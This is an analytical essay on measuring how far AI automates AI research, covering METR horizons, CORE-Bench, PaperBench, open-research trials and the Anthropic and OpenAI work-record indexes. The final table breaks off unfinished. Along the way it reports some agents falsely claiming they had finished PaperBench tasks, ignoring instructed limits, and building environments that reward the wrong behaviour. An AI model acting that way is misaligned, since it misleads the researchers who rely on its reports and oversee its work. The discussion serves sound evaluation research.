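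Measuring tasks by how long they take humans puts them on a common scale, but it doesn't make them representative. When METR (2026) updated the suite, it acknowledged that it had no rigid rule for choosing tasks and that the change slightly altered the quantity it was estimating. It also said the update had highlighted the need to define which distribution of tasks it wanted to measure. A claim that AI can do 12-hour tasks needs such a definition, because AI may do much better on 12-hour coding tasks than on 12-hour decisions about what to research.

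The human times are uncertain too. METR averages the times of people who succeeded, which can underestimate how long a hard task takes. Suppose two people finish a task in 4 and 6 hours, and a third gives up after 10. The successful attempts average 5 hours, but the three people together spent 20 hours to produce two solutions, or 10 hours per solution.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked the calculations to allow for such problems. Taking failed attempts into account raised the time horizons by 28 to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

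The trend is more robust than the individual values because an error that scales all task times equally doesn't change the growth rate. If the true human times were all 2.3 times as long, horizons of 1 and 2 hours would become 2.3 and 4.6 hours, which is still a doubling. An error that grew with task length would distort the trend. For example, if METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest people, the measured times for those tasks would be too short, and the horizon would be growing faster than the chart shows. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to check this.

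By early 2026, the larger problem was a lack of hard tasks. To estimate a model's horizon, METR needs some tasks that the model can do and others that it can't. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, which made it difficult to put an upper limit on its abilities. METR estimated the model's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that range is more than 12 times the bottom, which equals more than a year of progress if horizons double every four months.

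The suite also had few very long tasks, and METR had often guessed how long those would take a human. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, gives both as reasons not to take the 12-hour figure literally. That January, she had forecast that the best model would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Although the 12-hour estimate was noisy, she concluded that her forecast had been much too conservative.

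Adding longer tasks takes much more expert time. If three experts each spent eight hours on each of seven tasks, timing them would take 168 hours of work. If each task took a working month, or about 160 hours, the total would be 3,360 hours, well over a year and a half of work for one person. Failed attempts would add to this. As tasks get longer, it becomes more tempting to estimate human times instead of measuring them, which makes the results less certain at the task lengths the best models have reached.

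### METR's November 2026 update

On November 20, 2026, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a set of evaluations of publicly available models on abilities that could speed up AI research. According to the second half of the title, these abilities are also getting harder to measure. The results don't cover any stronger systems that companies were using internally.

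The update added tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, and others that were more open-ended. According to Newsroom America's summary of an MIT Technology Review report, some abilities continued to improve exponentially, but models remained weaker at tasks requiring judgment than at coding.

In one of the judgment tasks, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers scored the designs. They considered none of them useful. This task is much closer to real AI research than a Kaggle competition is, because designing an evaluation means deciding what is worth measuring. METR's staff design evaluations themselves, so they should be good judges. But "useful" is a high bar, and to know how far behind the models are, we would need to know how often the staff would call a colleague's first design useful. The result also can't show whether the designs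 are getting better, because a model would still score zero if its designs had improved from hopeless to nearly usable.

In another task, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Philosophy is very different from training language models, but rating an argument resembles rating a research idea because no program can compute the right answer. The result fits what some of Field and colleagues' interviewees said, that AI can produce ideas more easily than it can judge them. Still, a model that rates philosophical arguments badly could be good at predicting which training method will work, since experiments provide feedback on training methods.

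The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the move toward more creative evaluations. He was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks, and said a fuller understanding would take much more work.

These tasks show why progress is getting harder to measure even when METR can think of suitable work. A program can score a thousand attempts overnight, but if a researcher needs an hour to judge one proposed evaluation, judging a thousand would take about half a working year, and a second researcher might disagree. Studies of how much AI speeds up developers have a different problem. Developers now often run agents on several tasks at once, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), so the time between starting and finishing a task no longer shows how much work went into it.

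## Benchmarks built from papers and open research questions

Benchmark designers can use a published paper as a realistic research task with a known result. They can give an agent the authors' code to rerun, or withhold the code and have the agent rebuild the work from the text. Questions without a known answer need a different kind of grader. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the questions behind two unpublished papers and had the papers' authors review the agents' work.

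### Rerunning code that already works

*CORE-Bench* (Siegel, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) contains 270 tasks built from 90 papers in computer science, medicine and social science. In each task, an agent answers questions about the output of a paper's code, such as a model's accuracy after ten rounds of training, and passes only if it gets every question right.

Every paper appears at three levels of difficulty, which differ in how much of the work is already done.

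| Level | What the agent gets | What it still has to do | Best agent at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | The full output of a successful run | Find the answers | 60% |
| Medium | The code, instructions and a Dockerfile, a recipe that sets up the right software automatically | Run the recipe and find the answers | 58% |
| Hard | The code, the data and a readme file | Install the software, work out the right command, run it and find the answers | 21% |

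The best agent, which used GPT-4o, scored only two points lower when it had to run a ready-made recipe, but another 36 points lower when it had no recipe. Agents often tried to install the same library repeatedly until they hit the cost limit. The best agent also had trouble reading results, failing 40% of the Easy tasks, which didn't require it to run anything. It correctly answered 88% of the questions about text output but only 59% of those about figures.

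The Hard level was declared solved little more than a year after its release. On Princeton's Holistic Agent Leaderboard, Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) scored 42% with CORE-Agent, the software Siegel and colleagues had written for their benchmark, and 78% with Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding agent. The leaderboard's developers then corrected some grading errors by hand and announced the outcome in a post titled *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*.

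Once agents could do nearly all the tasks, mistakes in the benchmark became visible in the agents' logs. Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, found errors in 15 tasks and shortcuts in 20, such as files that already contained the answer. They published a corrected set of 39 tasks, on which the best agent scored 100% and several others missed only one task.

| Version of CORE-Bench Hard | Model | Agent software | Score |
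|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 2024 | GPT-4o | CORE-Agent | 21% |
| Original, 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | CORE-Agent | 42% |
| Original, 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Code | 78% before grading corrections |
| Corrected, 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | CORE-Agent | 100% |

It's hard to say how much of this rise came from better models. On the corrected tasks, GPT-5.4 scored 95% with OpenAI's Codex software and 51% with CORE-Agent, while Opus 4.6 did slightly better with CORE-Agent than with Claude Code. A poor match between model and software can lower a score by more than a year of model progress raises it.

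Nadgir and colleagues also asked several agents to state their confidence after each attempt. The agents succeeded 93% of the time but reported an average confidence of 32%, and their confidence predicted which answers were right no better than chance. If such an agent reproduces 100 papers and gets 7 wrong, a researcher may have to check all 100 to find the 7.

In a small randomized experiment with 20 other papers, people working with an agent reproduced results about twice as fast as people working alone. The true gain is probably larger, because a fifth of the people working alone hit the three-hour limit. Still, the speedup is much more modest than a perfect benchmark score might suggest.

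CORE-Bench also leaves out the papers that are hardest to reproduce. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) criticizes it for taking all its papers from CodeOcean, a platform that favors projects that already reproduce. Siegel and colleagues chose CodeOcean for this reason, since checking about a hundred ordinary papers by hand would have taken too long. In a 2022 machine learning challenge they examined, only 18 of 28 papers with available code and data were fully reproducible. With the other ten, an agent has to work out whether the failure comes from the paper or from the agent's own setup. Owen's participant P5 raised the same problem about agents that report a failed method.

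Siegel and colleagues also excluded code that takes more than 45 minutes to run. So agents have mastered rerunning working code that needs little compute. Only about a third of the corrected tasks come from computer science.

### Rebuilding a paper from its text

OpenAI's *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) uses 20 papers from the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning. An agent gets a paper and some clarifications from its authors, but not the original code. The agent has to write all the code, plus a script that reruns the experiments. The graders run this script on a fresh machine, which lets them tell real results from numbers the agent typed in.

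For each paper, Starace and colleagues worked with one of its authors to write a rubric, which breaks broad requirements into a tree of more specific ones. Together the rubrics contain 8,316 requirements specific enough to grade as pass or fail, which fall into three kinds. The examples below illustrate these kinds using the sparse attention project.

| Kind | What the judge looks for | Illustration | Number |
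|---|---|---|---|
| Code Development | Source code that appears to implement something correctly | A function that compares each token with 500 others | 3,674 (44%) |
| Execution | Evidence that a particular step ran | The script fine-tuned the model and recorded its error | 4,076 (49%) |
| Result Match | Output that agrees with a particular result in the paper | The model lost quality on long texts but not on short ones | 566 (7%) |

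Matching the results would be enough to show that an agent had replicated a paper, but Starace and colleagues added the other two kinds to give agents credit for partial progress.

The selection still favors cheap, clearly described research, but researchers at AI companies can't limit their projects to such work. Starace and colleagues excluded papers that required training on several machines, data collected from people, or closed models such as GPT-4, as well as papers that didn't give enough detail to reproduce the work.

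### A score of 41% with no results

One of the 20 papers presents FRE, a method that lets an AI system pursue new goals without further training. The rubric's requirement that "the necessary methods have been implemented" has a weight of 3. A requirement several levels below it concerns rewards, which measure how well the system is doing. The code must rescale each reward to between 0 and 1, multiply it by 32 and round down, so a rescaled reward of 0.5 goes into bin 16.

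The tree below is a simplified version of the real rubric. The weight of 3 and the requirements about the model's two parts and the bins come from that rubric, but the other weights and all the grades are invented.

| Level | Requirement | Weight | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Environments set up | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | Methods implemented | 3 | 0.75 |
| 2 | Model architecture implemented | 1 | 0.5 |
| 3 | Model has the two parts described in the paper | 1 | 1 (pass) |
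| 3 | Rewards sorted into 32 bins | 1 | 1 (pass) |
| 3 | Decoder built as described | 2 | 0 (fail) |
| 2 | Training procedure implemented | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | Results match the paper | 4 | 0 |

The judge grades only the most specific requirements. Every score above them is a weighted average of the scores directly below. For the architecture, this gives

(1 × 1 + 1 × 1 + 2 × 0) / 4 = 0.5.

Averaging that with the training procedure gives 0.75 for the methods. The score for the whole paper is then

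(1 × 1 + 3 × 0.75 + 4 × 0) / 8 ≈ 0.41.

So an agent can score 41% without reproducing any of the paper's results. Another agent could get the same score by matching some results and leaving out others. The score also doesn't measure how much of the difficult work an agent has done, because requirements are weighted by their importance to the paper, not by their difficulty.

### What happened after agents wrote the code

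The scores for each kind of requirement are therefore more informative than the total. The table shows average percentages from PaperBench's launch in April 2025. The agents attempted all 20 papers, while the human scores are the best of three attempts on three papers.

| Who did the work | Code Development | Execution | Result Match | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, up to 12 hours | 35.4 | 1.8 | 0.7 | 21.0 |
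| o1, kept working for 12 hours | 43.3 | 4.5 | 0.0 | 24.4 |
| o1, kept working for 36 hours | 42.4 | 7.4 | 1.4 | 26.0 |
| People with machine learning PhDs or studying for one, 48 hours | 72.4 | 20.4 | 8.9 | 41.4 |

Agents wrote a lot of code that appeared correct but rarely got it to run the experiments. People's scores also dropped sharply, so part of the pattern comes from the task. An experiment runs only if all the code it depends on works, and its results can match the paper's only if it has run.

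Agents also lost points by stopping early. Most models often ended an attempt well before the time limit, claiming they had finished or couldn't solve a problem. A submission without the script for rerunning the experiments gets zero on every Execution and Result Match requirement, however good its code is. The scripts agents submitted ran for an average of five and a half minutes, out of an allowed 12 hours. That is too short for most of the experiments in a typical machine learning paper, so many agents probably never tried to run the full experiments.

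People benefited much more from extra time than o1 did. The model was ahead in the first few hours but barely improved after the first hour, and people overtook it after about a day. On the three papers that allow a direct comparison, people scored 41.4% and o1 scored 26.6%.

PaperBench was far from saturated in 2025, when even the best human attempts met less than half of the weighted requirements. But companies have since replaced the models tested several times, so the scores show where earlier agents failed and are a poor guide to what agents can do now.

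PaperBench is expensive to repeat. One attempt at all 20 papers with o1 cost about $8,000 in model use alone. Starace and colleagues therefore offer a cheaper version, PaperBench Code-Dev, which grades only the code and doesn't run it. o1 scored 43% on this version. Its scores on the two versions correlated at 0.48, so one accounts for only about 23% of the variation in the other.

Researchers with small budgets have good reason to use the cheap version anyway. *What Makes AI Research Replicable?* (2025) used part of it and limited agents to one hour per paper. Results like these measure how well agents write code, the one part of the job they were already fairly good at, and provide almost no evidence about whether the experiments would work.

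### How reliable is the AI judge?

Grading one PaperBench submission takes a human expert tens of hours, so Starace and colleagues use a language model instead. They give the model the paper, one requirement and the relevant files, and it grades whether the submission meets that requirement. With o3-mini as the judge, grading costs about $66 per submission, compared with their estimate of about $1,200 for a human grader.

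The AI judge was tested against human grades for partial replications of five papers. It agreed with the human grade on 83% of requirements, compared with 48% for random guessing. The test also used F1 scores, which combine the share of the judge's passes that are correct with the share of true passes it finds. A perfect judge would score 1.

| Kind of requirement | F1 score of o3-mini | F1 score of random guessing |
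|---|---|---|
| Code Development | 0.72 | 0.45 |
| Execution | 0.82 | 0.48 |
| Result Match | 0.94 | 0.46 |

The judge was least reliable on code, where agents earned most of their points. This makes sense, because a judge can compare a number in the output with one in the paper, but reading code tells it much less than running the code would. Even the requirement about bins is ambiguous, because it puts a reward of exactly 1 in bin 32, but the last of 32 bins is number 31 if the numbering starts at 0.

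Averaging over hundreds of requirements cancels most random errors but not consistent ones. Suppose a rubric has 400 equally weighted requirements, and the judge is wrong about 17% of those a submission meets and 17% of those it doesn't. A submission that truly meets 100 of them gets 83 correct passes and 51 false ones, so it scores 33.5% instead of 25%. One that meets 300 scores 66.5% instead of 75%. The judge would rank the two correctly but shrink the gap between them by about a third. The real judge can't give that many false passes to weak submissions, since GPT-4o scored only 4% overall, but we don't know how its errors change as submissions get better.

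The test also covered only five papers, and its replications weren't attempts to fool the judge. Starace and colleagues acknowledge that the judge still needs testing against such attempts, is less accurate than an expert, and can give different grades to the same work.

### Judging ideas and complete papers

*MLGym* (2025), by Nathani, Madaan and colleagues, proposes levels of research capability that range from reproducing existing results to pursuing a long-term research agenda. CORE-Bench and PaperBench both belong at the lowest level, although one was much harder for agents than the other. Reproduction can mean running someone's program or rewriting it from a description, so a single rating for that level would hide the difference.

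The more open-ended benchmarks use research questions whose answers nobody knows in advance. In *MLR-Bench* (Chen, Xiong and colleagues, 2025), agents produce ideas, proposals, experiments and papers on 201 topics from research workshops. According to Kirgis and colleagues, an AI judge uses structured review rubrics to score each stage and the complete manuscripts.

Scoring the stages separately may show whether an agent's bad paper came from a bad idea or from a good one carried out badly. But a judge of new ideas has to predict whether they will work. It has less evidence than PaperBench's judge, which can compare a submission with a finished paper and a rubric that the paper's author has approved.

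That prediction is difficult. Kong, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Auto-Research*, a survey of AI systems that do research, report that AI-generated ideas often look promising but get weaker once someone implements them. An agent could therefore score highly for ideas that its own experiments would later contradict.

### Reliable and fragile work within the same stage

Kong and colleagues divide research into eight stages: generating ideas, reviewing literature, coding and experiments, tables and figures, writing, peer review, responding to reviewers, and presenting the work. They conclude that AI does best when a task is structured, draws on sources the AI can look up, and can be checked externally. It is much less reliable with new ideas, research-level experiments and scientific judgment.

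This boundary mostly falls within individual stages. In six of the eight stages, Kong and colleagues describe work that looks finished but may not be sound.

| Stage | What AI can produce | What may be wrong with it |
|---|---|---|
| Generating ideas | A promising proposal | It gets weaker when someone implements it |
| Coding and experiments | Code that runs | It implements the wrong algorithm |
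| Writing | A fluent manuscript | Its claims lack support |
| Peer review | A coherent review | It is too lenient, or someone has manipulated it |
| Responding to reviewers | A promise to revise the paper | Nobody makes the revision |
| Presenting the work | A clear poster or post | It simplifies the results beyond the evidence |

Calling a whole stage automatable can therefore be misleading. In the sparse attention project, AI might write a function that runs quickly but leaves out the tokens that matter most. Someone who rated "coding" by whether the program ran would count this as a success.

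The eight stages also fit universities better than AI companies. Half of them concern writing a paper, getting it through review and publicizing it. None covers monitoring a large training run or deciding which project gets the chips, tasks that Epoch AI and others consider important.

Another survey, *AutoResearch AI* (2026), reaches a similar conclusion. It describes searching literature, drafting, coding and limited tool use as fairly easy to automate, but validating results, rejecting weak directions and interpreting evidence as much harder. The surveys draw on many of the same systems, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation.

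*AutoResearch AI* has its own scale, from L0 (people do everything) to L4 (AI does research without routine human involvement). It puts systems that write entire papers, such as Sakana's AI Scientist, at L2, because people still have to verify the results. On Epoch AI's scale, the same system could reach AL5 for a single task such as running an experiment. The two ratings are compatible because Epoch AI rates separate tasks, while the survey's levels depend on who controls the whole project.

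### Two unpublished research questions

Kirgis and colleagues wanted to test agents on whole projects without relying on an AI judge or on anonymous conference reviewers, whose decisions vary a lot. When the machine learning conference NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. A developer can also submit many AI-written papers and report only the one that is accepted.

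They used two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS in 2026 but not yet made public, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. The first is about whether changing a language model's internal weights can control its personality traits separately. The second is about building a detector that gives an alarm when new data makes a model that predicts from tables of data less accurate.

Each agent used Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model use and access to chips for experiments. It could call on other agents and several AI reviewing tools. At least one author of each original paper then reviewed the result as they would a conference submission.

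The agents did essentially all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, fixed problems with rented chips, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. The only technical problem they couldn't solve was a bug in the software that ran them. Before the test, nine of the eleven collaborators who answered the question expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. Agents in PaperBench a year earlier rarely got as far as running their experiments, so this is a large change, but two projects are too few to show how general it is.

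The reviewers rejected both papers. On a scale from 1 to 6, the paper on personality traits got a 2 and the one on detectors a 1.

The original authors found the agents' initial ideas reasonable and similar to their own early approaches. But the agents tested these ideas on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and dropped them when the first results were disappointing. In the detector project, the agent ruled out six approaches within 14 hours, with about 110 hours left before the original deadline. It then concluded that no signal inside the model could improve on existing methods, which one reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called "a huge leap".

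The agents were good at proposing hypotheses but bad at deciding what evidence would be enough to reject one and what to try afterwards. Models had a similar weakness in Epoch AI's research design tasks.

Kirgis and colleagues identify five recurring failures.

| Failure | What the agents did |
|---|---|
| Poor judgment of what makes a good paper | Presented weak negative results as important findings |
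| Little creativity after setbacks | Added caveats or made their claims narrower when reviewers criticized the design |
| Not starting over | Repeated and adjusted experiments, but never went back to look for a new approach |
| Poor use of resources | Finished with more than half of the model budget unspent |
| Forgetting instructions | Ignored rules on exploration time and exceeded the page limit |

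Resource limits explain little of the result, because the agents stopped with much of their budget unused. The agent working on personality traits had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five.

The AI reviewers raised many of the same criticisms as the human reviewers, including the badly chosen data. But they listed these criticisms among many minor ones, and the agents responded mostly to the minor ones. The agents' own reviewer never recommended accepting a draft, though its usual verdict of "Weak Reject" was milder than the authors' verdict. One outside tool, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, recommended accepting early drafts. There were only two papers and both were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have been right each time, and testing whether AI can recognize good research would require good papers too.

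The human grading has weaknesses too. The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way, so they may have been less open to a different approach. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some members of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is close. The team published the reviews so that others could check them. It also published the agents' logs for the one paper that is now public.

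Kirgis and colleagues also don't report giving a PhD student the same question and six days. The agents fell short of a good paper, but the original researchers worked on their questions for months, and NeurIPS rejects most submissions. The result therefore doesn't show how far the agents fell short of a person with the same deadline.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated the detector project with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI's own agent software. This agent used more realistic data than the first, but it spent its whole $3,000 in about two days, mostly on trying out hypotheses, and had little left to test its best one properly. The researchers judged that it also failed to make a new contribution. The repeat makes it less likely that the first agent's software caused the failures, although both attempts used the same question.

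Kirgis and colleagues don't know how much of the work at leading AI companies resembles these projects. If most progress comes from improving a known metric, such as a model's error or speed, agents that are good at engineering could accelerate progress considerably without being able to write a good paper. Finding out would require evidence about how the companies' researchers spend their time.

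## Ratings drawn from work records at Anthropic and OpenAI

AI companies have better evidence than outsiders about how their researchers work, because employees discuss their work in writing and agents log what they do. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began publishing figures drawn from these records.

Anthropic estimated how much of its AI research and development Claude leads, whereas OpenAI estimated how often agents finish the tasks researchers give them. If researchers give agents 10 of their 100 tasks and the agents finish 9, the agents have a 90% success rate but do only 9% of the researchers' tasks.

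### How Anthropic built its index

Anthropic published its R&D Automation Index, which it describes as a prototype, on September 17, 2026. The index uses Epoch AI's scale from AL0 (not used) to AL5 (autonomous). *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology site IT之家, describes how Anthropic built the index.

Anthropic used a sample of internal work records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026 to compile a list of about 15,000 tasks in model research and development. It sorted the tasks into a tree of 542 categories, 378 of them at the finest level. Claude then investigated how people carried out the work and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude model assigned the automation levels.

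Anthropic's list has 378 categories and is about six times as long as Epoch AI's. Its finest categories still cover about 40 tasks each on average. If the judge gives a whole category one level, a category in which Claude leads 15 tasks and helps with 25 has to be rated as if Claude led all 40 or helped with all 40.

By August 2026, Claude led 26% of the measured work, up from less than 1% in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* adds that more than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above and none was at AL5. That leaves roughly two-thirds of the work at AL3, where Claude did large pieces under close human direction.

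The zero at AL5 may partly reflect a strict definition. On Epoch AI's scale, an agent can reach AL5 on a single task, such as watching a run overnight. Anthropic's AL5, as Mint describes it, requires an AI system to identify a problem, decide what work is needed, develop and test a solution, and deploy it. An agent that watches runs without any help might not qualify under that definition.

A fairly even shift in the ratings could have raised the share of tasks at AL4 from under 1% to 26% in six months. If the tasks are spread along the scale in a bell curve, and 90% are at AL3 or above at the end, the average task has to move up by about nine-tenths of a level for the share at AL4 to rise from 1% to 26%. That is fast, but it isn't a 26-fold increase in what Claude can do. The share would also grow slowly at first, faster as the middle of the curve crossed the threshold, and slowly again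 at the end, so it would be unwise to predict later shares by drawing a straight line through the two points.

### A share of what?

IT之家's account gives no weights for the categories, and the result could depend heavily on them. For example, Anthropic says that in April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes to reduce a class of errors in the company's programming interface. According to Anthropic, the engineer who oversaw the work estimated that a person would have needed four years to do it.

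Four years is about 8,000 working hours. A team of ten works about 1,600 hours in a month. If Anthropic weighted tasks by how long they would take people, this project would count for five times as much as everything the team did that month. If it weighted them by the hours people spent, and the engineer needed 20 hours to supervise, the project would count for about 1%. If every task had equal weight, the project would be one task among many.

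Anthropic also says that employees now use Claude for work that otherwise wouldn't have been done. These additional tasks raise the share of work that Claude leads without replacing anything people used to do, so an index could rise even if researchers were still doing the same work as before.

The choice of July matters too. If Anthropic rated the same July tasks for February and August, the mix of work would stay fixed, so changes in the mix would not distort the trend. But the July tasks would include work that became common only because AI made it easier, and leave out work that people had stopped doing by then.

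Sampling from records also misses work that leaves no record. Agents log their steps, while a researcher may settle an important question in conversation or on a walk. Suppose Claude leads 20 of 100 tasks, and 90% of those appear in the records but only 60% of the others do. The records then contain 18 tasks that Claude led and 48 that it didn't, so Claude's share looks like 27% instead of 20%. The missing tasks would probably include a lot of planning, which screen recordings are also likely to undercount.

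### Claude as the judge of Claude's work

Anthropic used Claude to investigate the tasks and to rate them. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledges that no standard method exists for such measurements and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work carries a risk.

If the same method produced the February figure and the later one, random errors in one rating out of ten can't explain the rise. A judge that wrongly promoted one in ten of the tasks below AL4 and wrongly demoted one in ten of those at AL4 would report a true share of 20% as 26%. But the same judge would have reported about 10% for February even if Claude had led nothing, and Anthropic reported less than 1%.

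Errors that depend on how the work looks are harder to rule out. The line between AL3 and AL4 is especially hard to draw from records. A record may contain three short messages from the researcher and thousands of lines from the agent. If one of those messages was "use the longer documents instead", it may have saved the project, but a judge could easily read it as a small correction. Such cases would have been rarer in February, when Claude did less, so this kind of error could grow along with the true share.

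Using a separate judge prevents an agent from grading its own session, but two Claude models can still share blind spots. If an agent misreads why a training run failed and writes a convincing explanation, a closely related model may believe it.

It is also unclear whether the company would prefer a high or low share. A high share can impress customers and investors, but it can also strengthen the case for regulation. The better remedy is to have people rate some of the same tasks. With a random sample of 400 tasks, the share at AL4 would be accurate to within about 4 percentage points either way, apart from the raters' errors. At 15 minutes per task, this would take 100 hours. The procedure IT之家 describes has no such step, although in PaperBench, comparing the AI judge's grades with human grades showed where the judge was weakest.

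### Can Claude choose a better next step?

An automation level depends on what people let AI do. In June 2026, Anthropic published a more direct test of research judgment. It used sessions from between January and March in which Anthropic researchers worked with Claude Code on open-ended problems, such as a training run that kept crashing or a model that scored poorly on a benchmark for no clear reason.

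Anthropic looked for moments when the researcher pursued a direction that led the session off course before it recovered, and found 129. It showed several Claude models only the work up to each of these moments and asked what they would do next. Another Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model or the researcher had suggested the better step.

Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best model in November 2025, won 51% of these comparisons. Claude Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026. With 129 moments, each percentage could be off by 8 or 9 points by chance, but the 13-point difference is probably real.

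The set contains only moments where the researcher chose badly, so these numbers do not show that Claude has better judgment than Anthropic's researchers. Anthropic says that this isn't a like-for-like comparison. To check the judge, it ran the same test on 127 moments where the researcher's next move was already strong, and the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time.

How often a model would win overall depends on how common detours are. Suppose it wins 64% of the time when the researcher's choice was a detour and 20% when the choice was a good one. If one decision in ten is a detour, the model would win about 24% of all comparisons. It would win more than half only if detours made up more than two-thirds of the researcher's decisions.

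The 20% may understate the model's ability, though. When the researcher has already picked the best available step, a model can match it but can't improve on it, so it can fail to win without choosing worse. These researchers were also already working with Claude, so the model wasn't compared with an unaided person.

Nobody carried out the models' suggestions, so the judge knew that the researcher's direction had failed but could only guess how the alternative would have turned out. This gave the models' suggestions an advantage. Both models benefited, so the rise from 51% to 64% is more informative than either number.

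The test covers how a model chooses the next step in an investigation that a person has already started. Anthropic argues that daily research is largely a series of such choices, which seems right for debugging and much of analysis. The test can't cover the decision to work on sparse attention in the first place, because the session begins after that decision. A series of good steps can also lead to a dead end. The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study made many reasonable adjustments but never went back to look for a new approach.

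### How OpenAI estimated success without human help

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on September 6, analyzed how its researchers used coding agents. An AI classifier judged whether the agent had succeeded in sessions from January to July. OpenAI grouped the tasks by how long it estimated a person would take, and left out those with uncertain outcomes. Its chart of success over time also omitted any point with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users.

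Leaving out uncertain outcomes can change the success rate. Suppose the classifier finds 40 successes, 30 failures and 30 unclear cases among 100 tasks. The reported rate is 40 out of 70, or 57%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 70%. Clear outcomes are also more likely for work that is easy to check, such as code that must pass a test, than for work such as explaining a surprising result, where the answer may stay uncertain for weeks.

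Success rates generally rose in the September report, but a task could count as a success even if a person had helped the agent. Over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. The overall success rate for tasks of that length was therefore more than double the rate that agents achieved without help.

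The same report claimed that OpenAI had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". OpenAI defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People often had to intervene in much shorter tasks, so the claim can't mean that the system does such work reliably by itself.

OpenAI's report *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* followed on November 18. It gives estimated success rates for tasks that agents completed on their own.

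| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The rate doubled for the shorter tasks and nearly tripled for the longer ones. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) points out that the time bands are estimates of human effort. If the estimator tends to judge a task easier once an agent has finished it, some successes will be placed in too short a band.

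An agent with a 46% success rate saves less than 46% of a researcher's time if she has to check its work and redo the tasks it fails. Suppose a task would take her three hours and checking the agent's result takes half an hour. On average she saves 0.46 × 3 − 0.5 ≈ 0.9 hours, or about 30%. She would save more if she could repair the failed attempt, and nothing if checking took an hour and 23 minutes.

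Anthropic reported in June that Claude Code succeeded in 76% of sessions on the most open-ended tasks in May, up 50 points in six months. A Claude judge counted a session as successful if the agent clearly did what the user asked without needing corrections. The 76% and OpenAI's 35% don't show which company has the better agents, because Anthropic sorted sessions by how open-ended they were, while OpenAI sorted tasks by how long they take a human. An open-ended problem can take less time than a well-specified one, for example 20 minutes instead of eight hours.

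### The range from 79% to 25%

The average combines kinds of work with very different rates. OpenAI's November report gives rates for monitoring training runs, launching them, and writing code for inference and serving systems, which run finished models for users. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian account of the report, adds figures for technical questions and building environments. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* gives rates from August to October for three broader categories.

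| Work | Estimated success without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication (broader category) | 69% |
| Analysis (broader category) | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure (broader category) | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code for inference and serving | 25% |

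Agents did worst on three jobs that require building or launching something. Analysis ranks well above inference code, so the list doesn't divide simply into easy engineering and hard research.

Differences in task length may explain part of the gap. In October, the success rate was 11 points lower in the 4-to-8-hour band than in the 2-to-4-hour band. If every doubling in length had that effect, the 54 points between monitoring and inference code would correspond to about five doublings, or a ratio of about 30, such as between a ten-minute check and a five-hour coding job. So if the rates for each kind of work aren't adjusted for length, they may partly reflect that people ask agents for short checks and long programs.

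An overall success rate for monitoring can be misleading. Suppose 20 of 100 training runs develop a fault. An agent that always reported that everything was fine would be right 80 times but would detect no faults. OpenAI's agents may be doing far better than this, but to find out we would need separate rates for runs with faults and runs without them. The rate on faulty runs matters most, because an undetected fault in a large run can waste weeks of compute.

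The rates for inference code and for environments are harder to explain away. Code for serving models has to work with large existing systems, quickly and without interruption. An environment for training or evaluation has to reward the right behavior, and an agent can write one that runs without errors but gives high scores for the wrong behavior. TechRadar reports that seemingly finished work often needed close supervision because it could contain mistakes that took people substantial effort to correct.

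### The delegation effect

Researchers choose which tasks to give to agents, and their choices change as they learn what agents do well. A success rate covers only those tasks, so it can change even when the agents' abilities stay the same (the delegation effect).

Suppose a team has 100 routine tasks and 100 hard ones every month, and each would take a person about three hours. The team uses the same agent for the first two months and a better one in the third.

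| Month | Agent succeeds on routine tasks | Agent succeeds on hard tasks | Tasks handed over | Reported success rate | Rate if the team handed over everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
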